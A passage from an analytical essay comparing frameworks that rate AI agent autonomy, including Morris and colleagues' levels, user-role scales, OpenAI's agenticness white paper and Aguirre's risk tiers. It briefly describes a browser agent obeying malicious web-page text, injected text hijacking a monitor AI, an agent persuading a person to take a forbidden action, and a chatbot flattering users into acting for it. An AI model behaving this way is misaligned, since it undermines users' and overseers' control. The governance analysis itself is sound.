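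Some evidence suggests that people, and not only models, set the level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in the three months to January 2026, growing smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the gap between new and experienced users is hard to explain by capability, since both groups have access to the same product.

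The same data show a weakness in the scale, which has no obvious place for work that is both highly automated and closely controlled by a person. Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but they also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Morris and colleagues themselves cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that high automation can coexist with high human control, yet their scale runs from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous AI".

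### Have personal assistants reached Level 5?

Autonomous personal assistants are the only example at Level 5, and the September 2025 revision still marks them "not yet unlocked". A year later they were ordinary products. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes agents such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark that read email, run errands and shop for their users. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises an assistant that works "even while you're sleeping". The assistant runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, part of Google's faster and cheaper line of models.

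The entry was wrong as a forecast about products. People were leaving assistants to work overnight before anyone had shown that a model could match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. One could defend the forecast by arguing that the models of late 2026 are already Exceptional AGI, but this is hard to establish without the missing benchmark, and it would have to be true of the cheaper models too.

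However, the definition of Level 5 is stricter than the example suggests. Morris and colleagues define a fully autonomous AI as one that acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult humans. Google built Spark to consult the user before high-stakes actions. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a task running in Spark's remote browser also stops at some points, such as a sign-in page, until the user takes over. Users of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer projects, decide when the agent checks in and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

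Asking for help doesn't rule these assistants out of Level 5, since a Level 5 system is supposed to do so. The rating depends on whether the agent can tell for itself that a decision needs a human, or stops only where its makers and users have told it to. A compulsory halt at every sign-in page isn't evidence of judgement. Claude Code's behaviour is slightly better evidence, because it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

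Most of these assistants therefore fit Level 4 better. The AI does most of the work, while the human gives guidance and does occasional sub-tasks, such as signing in. The table lists this arrangement as likely with Expert AGI.

Other agents don't fit any level on the scale. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, doesn't stop for approval once the user has started a task. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. An agent that strangers can redirect isn't reliably aligned, so Comet falls short of Level 5. It doesn't fit Level 4 either, because the user has little chance to guide it during a task. Morris and colleagues have no level for an untrustworthy agent that people leave unsupervised, which is the case a regulator would most want to identify.

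The forecast about Level 5 proper is still open, but it is partly true by definition. Knowing when to ask for help is both a condition of Level 5 and one of the metacognitive abilities that Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test. A system that meets this condition has already moved some way toward a high AGI rating, so finding that full autonomy and high capability arrive together would be less informative than it sounds.

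### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang look at the same relation from the user's side. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that autonomy can vary while capability stays fixed, they imagine a single agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, that gets a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

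| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for preferences; the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
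| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report alone; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

The top level here is nearly the reverse of the top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme. An L5 agent gives the user no way to contribute, so it cannot consult anyone, whereas their Level 5 agent must know when to consult. L5 also requires no competence. This difference helps explain why sources disagree about whether fully autonomous agents are already in use. Lassiter and Bent, following earlier work, write that they are not. Staufer and colleagues use the five user roles to grade 30 deployed agents, and place browser agents at L4 to L5 and many business agents at L3 to L5 once a company has set them running. Comet, which fits nowhere on the earlier scale, gets L4 to L5. Both accounts can be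 true if "fully autonomous" means trustworthy alone for Lassiter and Bent and unattended for Staufer and colleagues.

ChatGPT Agent alone spans L2 to L4. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user can take control and hand it back (L2), the agent can ask for feedback (L3), and it can sometimes continue if no feedback comes (L4). HubSpot's business agents are at L1 to L3 while someone is designing them and at L5 when events such as a database change trigger them.

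Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Their suggested test starts with no user involvement, which corresponds to L5, and adds more in each round until the agent passes a set of tasks. This undermines their own separation of autonomy from capability. An incompetent agent that gives its user no way to intervene is L5 by design, but it would fail the first round and receive a lower level, if it could pass at all. A certificate meant to warn people about unsupervised agents would therefore understate the independence of the least competent ones. Assessors would do better to inspect what the agent lets its user do and record its success rate separately. The five roles have nevertheless been adopted elsewhere. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses them to determine how much governance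 an agent needs.

### Separate scales for capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) make the separation explicit by giving each system a capability level and a permission level. They wrote the scheme for company reviewers who must decide whether to approve an agent. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission scale runs from A1, where the agent does a bounded task on explicit command, to A5, where people set policies and the agent makes the decisions. A system's permission level may not exceed its capability level, so a C4 system can operate at A4 or below. Reviewers choose a permission level within that limit by considering risk, accountability and whether people can undo the agent's actions.

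One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is at C4 because it breaks a request into steps and assigns them to specialised sub-agents. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only advise (A2), because choosing the wrong size of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

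Zheng and colleagues turn Morris and colleagues' unlocking rule into a rule for approval, and their pair C4/A3 records a system's capability, which a single autonomy level would leave out. But their limit on autonomy is too strict for simple machines. C1, which allows only A1, includes isolated manufacturing systems, yet a welding robot can safely run for months without anyone commanding each weld. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. Zheng and colleagues could allow for this too if they assessed capability relative to the task.

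### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI, by contrast, has reportedly made agents a stage of technical progress. In July 2024 Bloomberg reproduced an internal document with five levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the levels are, in order, chatbots, reasoners that solve problems as well as people do, agents ("systems that can take actions"), innovators that help people invent things, and organizations, meaning AI that can do everything a whole organization does. At the time, executives placed the company at the first level. Quartz describes the third level as AI that can act for "several days" on a user's behalf, which is much more demanding than Axios' wording, since a program that sends one email can take actions.

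Systems need not acquire these abilities in the order listed. AlphaFold aids discovery without holding a conversation or carrying out tasks for a user, and a system that reasons poorly can still take many actions if it has access to an email account. The list also makes autonomy part of progress. This fits OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A company that judges itself this way has a reason to see a product that asks permission as less advanced than one that doesn't. For Morris and colleagues, both products could use the same model, at the same AGI level, and the one that asks permission could be the better choice.

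## OpenAI's four components of agenticness

In December 2023, OpenAI published a white paper that treats being an agent as a matter of degree, not a stage of progress as in the list Bloomberg reproduced seven months later. Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They took the phrase "agentic AI systems" from Chan and colleagues. Only one item on Chan and colleagues' list, underspecification, requires a system to accomplish anything, whereas every part of Shavit and colleagues' definition does.

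### The four components

The table below sets out the four components, with the pair of systems that illustrates each:

| Component | What an assessor considers | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A classifier that can only label texts as law or programming | A system that correctly answers analytical questions in both fields |
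| Environmental complexity | How complex the settings are in which the system succeeds: whether they cross domains, involve several parties, last a long time or call for several tools | A system that plays only chess | A system that plays any board game expertly |
| Adaptability | How well the system reacts to new or unexpected circumstances | Rule-based customer-service software | A human customer-service representative |
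| Independent execution | How reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision | An ordinary car | A car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself under set conditions |

Goals can include targets for reliability, speed and safety. Booking a flight is a simpler goal than booking one within a minute without ever exceeding the budget. Measuring difficulty by what humans find hard gives some odd results. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers counts as difficult even though it is trivial for a computer.

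The board-game comparison is easy to accept because the second system can play chess and everything else, so nobody has to work out how complex chess is. The comparison doesn't help rank systems whose abilities don't overlap. A travel assistant that spends a week arranging a trip with an airline, a hotel and three colleagues meets more of the listed criteria than a chess program does, but each of its decisions may be easier than a good chess move.

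The example of higher adaptability is a human representative, who can handle an unprecedented request without learning anything lasting from it. The component is therefore more about coping with surprises than about learning, though Bent later recasts it as learning.

Developers can raise a system's scores without building a new model. Shavit and colleagues mention that step-by-step written reasoning helps a language model with strategy, running code helps it with independent execution, and web browsing helps it with adaptability. A physical body does not in itself raise a system's scores, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. A system also doesn't score higher for choosing its own goals, because they generally have in mind systems that pursue goals set by humans.

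### Success as a condition of agenticness

Goal complexity covers the goals a system could *achieve*, and environmental complexity covers the settings in which it can achieve them. Adaptability depends on how *well* the system reacts. Independent execution requires the system to achieve its goals *reliably* with little help.

Reliability is especially hard to achieve on long tasks because, as Shavit and colleagues warn, rare errors compound over many actions. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. By the white paper's definition, this improvement makes the agent considerably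 more agentic, even without new tools or permissions. These figures underestimate the success rate of an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, which is one reason adaptability matters.

A careless system can score much higher under a definition based on freedom to act than under Shavit and colleagues' definition. For example, a shopping agent might have a credit card, work without supervision and buy the wrong thing half the time. If its user can only watch it or switch it off, it is at L5, the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. It also scores high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, since nobody stands between the agent and the purchase. On Shavit and colleagues' definition, its independent execution is poor because it so often buys the wrong thing.

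A high score on the white paper's components is therefore some evidence that people can rely on a system. But an agent could score low either because it has no freedom to act or because it has plenty and uses it badly, so a low score is no evidence that a system is harmless.

Shavit and colleagues don't strictly follow their own definition. Their abstract describes agentic systems as *pursuing* complex goals, and a system can pursue a goal badly. They also call some unreliable systems agentic. In one hypothetical example, a user outside Japan asks an "agentic AI assistant" to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. In another, software companies feel pressure to adopt agentic code generators whose code occasionally has serious security flaws.

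The code generators fit the definition because success comes in degrees, and they succeed on average despite failing in rare but important cases. The assistant also fits if buying the plane ticket was a rare mistake. If it made mistakes like that every week, it would still be pursuing complex goals with little supervision, but hardly achieving them.

### Is agenticness separate from performance and generality?

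Shavit and colleagues treat agenticness as a separate concept from how well a system performs a given task and how general its capabilities are. They say that improvements in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent, an idea they take from Morris and colleagues.

The claim that agenticness is separate from performance holds if performance means the result a system gets with whatever help it normally has. Suppose two coding assistants each solve 90% of problems when an engineer checks every step, but without the engineer one solves 85% and the other 40%. They perform equally well with help but differ greatly in independent execution. However, agenticness can't be separate from performance without help, because that is much of what independent execution measures.

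The claim about generality is harder to defend. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and an environment is more complex if it crosses domains. The board-game example is purely about breadth, since the higher-scoring system need not play chess any better than the chess program. If a developer extended the chess program to play Go, draughts and backgammon equally well, without changing how it plays chess or how much supervision it needs, the program would become more general. It would also become more agentic by definition, because the added breadth raises the score directly, even if the program gains no other ability to act as an agent.

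The best reply depends on the word "conceptually". A rectangle's width contributes to its area, but the two are different properties. Likewise, breadth can contribute to agenticness without being the same thing, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. In 2023, GPT-4 could discuss a vast range of subjects but, according to Shavit and colleagues, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could play only chess, yet they list it in a footnote among earlier agentic systems.

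One can also read "cross-domain" more narrowly, to mean that a single job spans several domains. A system built only to organise conferences has to handle contracts, travel and catering, so its environment crosses domains even though its range of goals is small.

This reply shows that agenticness and generality are different properties, but they are still not independent. Making a system more general while holding everything else fixed also makes it more agentic, just as widening a rectangle without changing its height increases its area. The narrower reading of "cross-domain" doesn't fit the board-game example, and the definition of goal complexity would still include the range of goals.

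Goal complexity combines difficulty with breadth, so a system that only proves very hard theorems and one that does a hundred easy office chores could get the same middling score for opposite reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later make generality a separate dimension, which lets an assessor tell the two systems apart.

### Assigning responsibility

The definition takes up little more than a page of the white paper, which is mainly about what the people involved with an agent should do. The cheesecake case shows why their responsibilities need to be settled. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer, the company that built the assistant on top of the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the assistant buy anything, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the blame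 may end up with someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. They propose that society agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that after an accident it is possible to see who departed from them. They offer seven as a start, and describe difficulties with each:

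| Practice | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the system for the task | Test information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately | An agent may pass each test but fail to chain the steps together |
| Limit its actions and require approval | Have the user authorise large payments | The agent could persuade another person to take a forbidden action for it |
| Set cautious defaults | Assume that users would rather not spend money | Too many clarifying questions make the agent annoying to use |
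| Make its activity legible | Show the user its written reasoning and a record of its actions | The model may not actually rely on the reasoning it writes down |
| Monitor it automatically | Have a second AI review its work | Malicious text that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too |
| Make its actions traceable | Give each running agent an identifier linked to its user | Criminals have strong reasons to forge identifiers |
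| Keep it interruptible | Let the user shut it down at any time | An agent stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations leaves two people misinformed |

The balance of responsibility can change with the setting. More may fall on the doctor using the agent if a hospital deploys it to make medical diagnoses, and more on the company if it sells the same agent as a consumer app.

Little of this depends on the exact definition. Shavit and colleagues set no score above which a practice such as human approval becomes compulsory, and they note that many or all of their practices apply under other definitions of agents. Approval and monitoring are most useful for agents that make mistakes, but a rule that required them only for highly agentic systems, in the white paper's sense, could exempt the careless shopping agent because its carelessness makes it less agentic.

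OpenAI doesn't explain why it includes success in its definition of agenticness. The most likely reason is that it also presents agenticness as a benefit. It suggests that a tool that only classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, while one that also compiled reports and asked patients follow-up questions without supervision could save much more time. The second tool would save that time only if it did the work well.

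### How OpenAI has defined agents since

OpenAI's later definitions are shorter and mostly don't treat agenticness as a matter of degree. *New tools for building agents* (2025), an OpenAI announcement for software developers, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", which is the definition Lassiter and Bent report. Willison's *OpenAI API* (2025), on a software blog, calls this "somewhat mushy", and it leaves open how much independence is enough. In 2026, OpenAI's developer page *Agents* still had nearly the same wording, and also mentioned tools and guardrails (limits on what an agent may do).

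This definition keeps independence and success, since "accomplish" implies success as much as "achieve" does. It drops complexity, so any task counts. The first code sample in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) is a "weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather. The guide also draws a line between agents and other programs, though Shavit and colleagues thought nobody could draw such a line clearly. It counts a program as an agent only if a language model controls how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. OpenAI expects such an agent to act reliably, correct itself where necessary and be able to return control to the user if it fails.

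As in the white paper, OpenAI used the word more loosely than it had defined it. In the 2025 announcement, it offered developers a model for building agents that operate a computer. At the time, the model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use on which humans completed 72.4%. OpenAI said the model was not yet highly reliable for such work and recommended human oversight.

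The closest later match to the four components is in OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, also from 2025. The guide describes agents that use tools, plan, decide and act independently, adapt during a task and complete complex work. In its counterpart to the customer-service example, expense software that follows fixed rules might freeze when the field for a new vendor is blank, whereas an agent can reason about the gap and continue. The guide presents these features as common to all agents and gives no scale for comparing one agent with another. OpenAI does distinguish agents with one tool from agents with several, but adds that having fewer tools need not limit what an agent achieves.

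OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published with that product in July 2025, introduces an "agentic model" by listing what it can do, such as conduct research, operate a browser and run code. The introduction doesn't use the 2023 scale, although a safety document would be a natural place for it.

By 2026 the meaning of "agent" varied with the product. On one day in April, OpenAI published two accounts of workspace agents, which teams set up inside ChatGPT. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as handling complex tasks and long-running workflows, and as improving with use because they have memory. *Workspace agents* (2026), a tutorial, defines an agent as a trigger, a process and a set of tools. It recommends agents for repeatable, structured work and ordinary chat for open-ended thinking. An agent that summarises marketing results every Monday morning fits the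 tutorial's definition but might score low on goal complexity and adaptability.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, uses "agentic" in another sense, to describe settings in which a model has to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. This sense is closer to Chan and colleagues' underspecification than to any one of the four components.

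The 2023 list of what makes an environment complex included long duration and the use of several tools, and both have since become engineering requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that useful agents need infrastructure that keeps them running reliably for days. OpenAI's current developer documentation describes agents that use tools, work with other agents and keep track of context from one step to the next.

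The white paper's division of responsibility has lasted better than its scale. In the 2026 policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It adds a fourth group, the services that host and run the models.

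## Autonomy, generality and intelligence: Aguirre's triad

Unlike Shavit and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre sets a threshold above which a safeguard becomes compulsory. Aguirre is a physics professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay Aguirre published in March 2025, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so that the letters stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Systems with only one or two of these properties can remain tools. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building systems with all three, at least until someone can show that people would stay in control of them.

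Morris and colleagues had already put performance, generality and autonomy in one framework, but their definition of AGI leaves autonomy out. Aguirre does not count a system that only answers questions as full AGI, however good its answers are.

### The three properties

In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. In an interview in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he illustrates autonomy by contrasting tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something" with systems that pursue goals independently.

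The essay also links each property to human abilities in which the AI of 2024 was weak, and an annex gives a test for counting a system as "strong" in each:

| Property | Abilities behind it | Test for "strong" | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning, agency, originality, self-direction, self-reference, self-awareness | Does many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving vehicles, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
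| Generality | Combining several senses, acting in a physical environment, flexible problem-solving | Has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and learns new ones well | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | Keeping to the truth, learning and memory, abstraction, modelling the world | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

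The abilities come from *At the threshold*, the fifth chapter of the essay Keep the Future Human, and they don't always match the tests. The abilities listed for autonomy describe a person's autonomy, but a trading bot passes the autonomy test with no originality or self-awareness, because the test requires only that a system can work on its own.

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a doubtful example of generality. It learned chess, Go and dozens of video games without being told the rules, but it has to train separately on each game, so its success is weak evidence that it can do tasks nobody trained it for.

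Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes what a system "could easily be made to" do, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision. Suppose an assistant has to ask before every purchase, but its developer could remove that requirement by changing a setting. The requirement lowers the assistant's level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, but the assistant is still strongly autonomous on Aguirre's test.

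### The regions of the diagram

Aguirre draws the properties as three overlapping circles, which produce seven regions. The essay mentions systems that fit them:

| Strong in | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program |
| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability |
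| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car, if it drives as well as an expert |
| Generality and intelligence | A passive "oracle" that answers questions on any subject |
| All three | Humans, but no AI system as of March 2025 |

The car needs its "if" because Aguirre describes it only as narrow and autonomous.

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls systems with only one of the three properties the least problematic. Those with two have wider uses but carry more risk, and managing them will take major effort. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can maim their owner, but only the tiger is inherently unsafe. The dangers Aguirre expects from AI tools include better scams, addictive content and help for people who want to make chemical weapons.

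Aguirre seems to draw the line around the combination because a system that lacks any one of the three properties leaves people with something to do. If it is passive, someone has to decide what to ask it and whether to act on the answer. If it is narrow, people handle everything outside its field. If it is weak, they can still catch its mistakes and do the job better themselves. Aguirre doesn't set out the argument in this form, but its parts appear in an earlier version of the essay, Aguirre (2024), *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. There Aguirre writes that a tool that can do everything "leaves little relevance for the tool-wielder", that an agent takes over people's decisions as well as their work, and that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors.

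The passive oracle is the hardest region to defend. Aguirre argues that a very capable system would give good advice over and over, until the human's role shrank to clicking "yes, go ahead". People could lose control that way without ever giving the system any autonomy. Aguirre therefore recommends keeping general systems at human level rather than superhuman level, and proposes a separate limit on computing power that applies to oracles as much as to agents. That limit would have to stop a superhuman oracle, because a system without autonomy falls outside the triple intersection.

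### Where "high" begins, and how the tiers count

The diagram needs only one threshold on each property, the point at which a system counts as "strong". A scale like A.0 to A.5 would help only if someone specified which level that was, and the levels below it would then hardly matter. Siri and GPT-4 are far apart in ability, but both fall short of strong intelligence, so the diagram does not need to separate them on that property.

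An annex to the essay turns the thresholds into five risk tiers. A safety case, in this table, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
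| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus controllability, a permanent kill switch and other specifications |
| RT-4 | Over a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limit is 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift it.

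Below that limit, the tier depends on how many of the three properties a system has. Three yes-or-no properties allow eight profiles, which the count reduces to four tiers. Gaining a property never moves a system down, so a system never ranks below one it dominates. The count also ranks systems when neither dominates the other. For example, a general and intelligent oracle goes into RT-2, above a trading bot that is strong only in autonomy. GPT-4, strong only in generality, shares RT-1 with that bot.

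Counting the properties is a milder version of the mistake of adding up levels, because it assumes that autonomy, generality and intelligence matter equally. Aguirre gives no argument that they do, and partly concedes the point in a footnote suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The reason for the higher tier would be the system's subject, which none of the three properties covers.

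Under Aguirre's liability proposal, a system with all three properties would count as abnormally dangerous, and its developers would face strict liability, making them responsible for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. The liability would also be joint and several, so all the responsible parties would be liable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. That would help in a case like the Japanese cheesecake, where the developer, the deployer and others can each blame someone else. Ordinary, fault-based liability would apply to a system that lacked any one of the properties, was built with little enough computing power, or had sufficient guarantees of safety. The developer would have to justify the exemption, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

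The thresholds are not yet precise enough for either purpose. "Complex actions" and "significant human oversight" could mean many things, and Aguirre leaves it to companies, working with nonprofits and governments, to define them. The standard for intelligence also varies. Full AGI requires all three properties at the level of top humans or above, while strong intelligence requires only expert level. Assessors consider the tasks a system does best when assigning a tier, but the tasks its makers intend it for when determining liability. A narrow legal AI system that drafts contracts expertly but gives poor advice in court cases could therefore count as strong in intelligence for its tier and weak for liability, if its makers sold it for court cases.

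The tiers also do not ban the triple intersection outright, even though Aguirre writes that the gate to full AGI must stay closed. A developer could in principle deploy an RT-3 system by meeting the requirements. These are severe because Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it. He hopes that companies facing these demands, with their executives personally liable for gross negligence, will decide not to build AGI until they can control it.

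### When autonomy became the third property

Aguirre's argument first appeared in 2023, when its target was "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning AI better than humans at cognitive tasks in general. In the 2024 version, Aguirre explains that the term is meant to keep generality and capability distinct, and compares the approach to a then-recent framework for classifying AGI. That version mentions agency only as one of 14 abilities in which AI still lagged behind people.

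The change is clearest in Aguirre's advice on building large systems out of smaller ones. In 2024 he advised that no opaque component should be both very general and superhumanly capable. By 2025 the advice was to keep every opaque component well short of AGI, which by then included autonomy. The 2024 version also warns that superhuman AI could replace people either as a tool that others misuse or as an agent, so being a tool was no reason to allow a system. The 2025 version would exempt developers from strict liability if they could show that a system was passive.

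Autonomy seems to have become the third property between mid-2024 and March 2025, since the older framing survives in text that mentions Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Aguirre doesn't explain the change, but one likely reason is that companies were turning from assistants to agents by early 2025. They had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Aguirre cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which does multi-step research on the internet, as a strong step toward agents.

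The other likely reason is that the computing limit could no longer rule out every dangerous system by itself. In 2024, Aguirre's example limit was 10²⁶ operations for training and 10¹⁶ per second for running a model. The 2025 figures are ten times higher for training and ten thousand times higher for running. Aguirre accepts that a limit is unlikely to prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low. The three properties separate the dangerous systems under the limit from the useful ones.

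### Bengio's three-part account of agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues published a different triad in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. They divide agency itself into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages or running code, and the changes it can make in the world with them. Goal-directedness is how far it acts to bring about outcomes it favours. Intelligence covers what it knows and how well it reasons with that knowledge.

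Aguirre's triad and the one from Bengio and colleagues both include intelligence. Aguirre's autonomy roughly corresponds to their affordances and goal-directedness together, but they don't list generality separately. Aguirre does because he wants to sort every kind of AI system, including self-driving cars and game-playing programs, while Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to build a very capable general system that isn't an agent.

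They would keep the intelligence and remove the rest. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain what it observes and answer questions with an explicit measure of uncertainty. It would not act in the world to please or imitate people. On Aguirre's diagram, it is an oracle. Aguirre would accept removing any one property, so a narrow autonomous system or a weak general agent could also pass.

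Splitting autonomy in two covers a case that Aguirre's test can miss, such as a chatbot with no tools that has learned to win users' approval. An assessor might call it passive because it can't take many-step actions by itself. But it has an objective and one important affordance, talking to people. It could flatter them or persuade them to act on its behalf. Withholding tools would leave the objective in place, whereas Bengio and colleagues would want to remove the objective as well.

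### Is autonomy too easy to add?

A short program, often called a scaffold or wrapper, can turn a question-answering model into an agent. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next action, such as a web search or a payment. It then carries out the action, returns the result to the model, and prompts it again. The model still only produces text, but the model and the program together act in the world. If this is all it takes, a short program could move any general and intelligent oracle into the region that Aguirre wants to keep empty. The limit on training would not prevent this, because a wrapper needs almost no further training.

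Keep the Future Human supplies some of the evidence for this objection. In it, Aguirre notes that wrappers can turn language models into agents, and he puts a 90% probability on human-level agency coming from combining current techniques with other known ones.

One reply to this objection is that a wrapper lets a model act but doesn't make it more skilled. Aguirre says earlier general systems were passive largely because they were incompetent and, like Shavit and colleagues, notes that small error rates compound over many steps. This probably explains why GPT-4 is not classed as strongly autonomous, even though people had been putting it in wrappers since 2023. But the reply gets weaker as models improve, because a more reliable model works better in the same wrapper. The objection therefore applies best to the most intelligent systems, the ones that most worry Aguirre.

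Aguirre grants much of this in a footnote to Keep the Future Human. He accepts that increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests developers could try training "myopic" systems with a deliberately poor ability to plan, or building pure oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

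Both have gaps. The wrapper can do some of a myopic model's planning by storing a plan and asking the model for one step at a time. An oracle would have to distinguish requests for action from requests for information, but "How do companies usually move money between these two banks?" could be either. The oracle's refusal to answer would also be a guardrail, and Aguirre says regulators should assume people will strip removable guardrails from any widely available model. By that standard, an oracle whose weights anyone can download may not count as passive.

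The definitions provide a better answer. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and a developer can claim the exemption for passive systems only if the system stays very limited "even under modest modification". A company therefore can't escape the rules by selling the model and leaving the customer to add the wrapper. The drawback is that hardly any highly intelligent general model would qualify as passive, so the oracle region of the diagram would be nearly empty.

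Consistent with the objection, companies by late 2026 were selling general-purpose assistants with the wrapper already attached, including some that work overnight. Such an assistant, if it runs on a model at least as good as o3, Aguirre's example of strong intelligence, would seem to meet all three tests and belong in RT-3, whether or not it reaches the top human level that full AGI requires.

A system can stay outside the intersection by being narrow, weak or passive, but these are not equally secure. Nobody can make AlphaFold general with a wrapper, since it would need different training. An assistant with a weak model stays weak until its maker swaps in a better one. Passivity is the easiest to undo, yet a developer gets the same credit for it under the tiers as for narrowness. Aguirre was still arguing for tools under human control in May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute podcast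 episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The episode describes these tools as "purpose-built", which suggests narrowness more than passivity.

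## Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profiles

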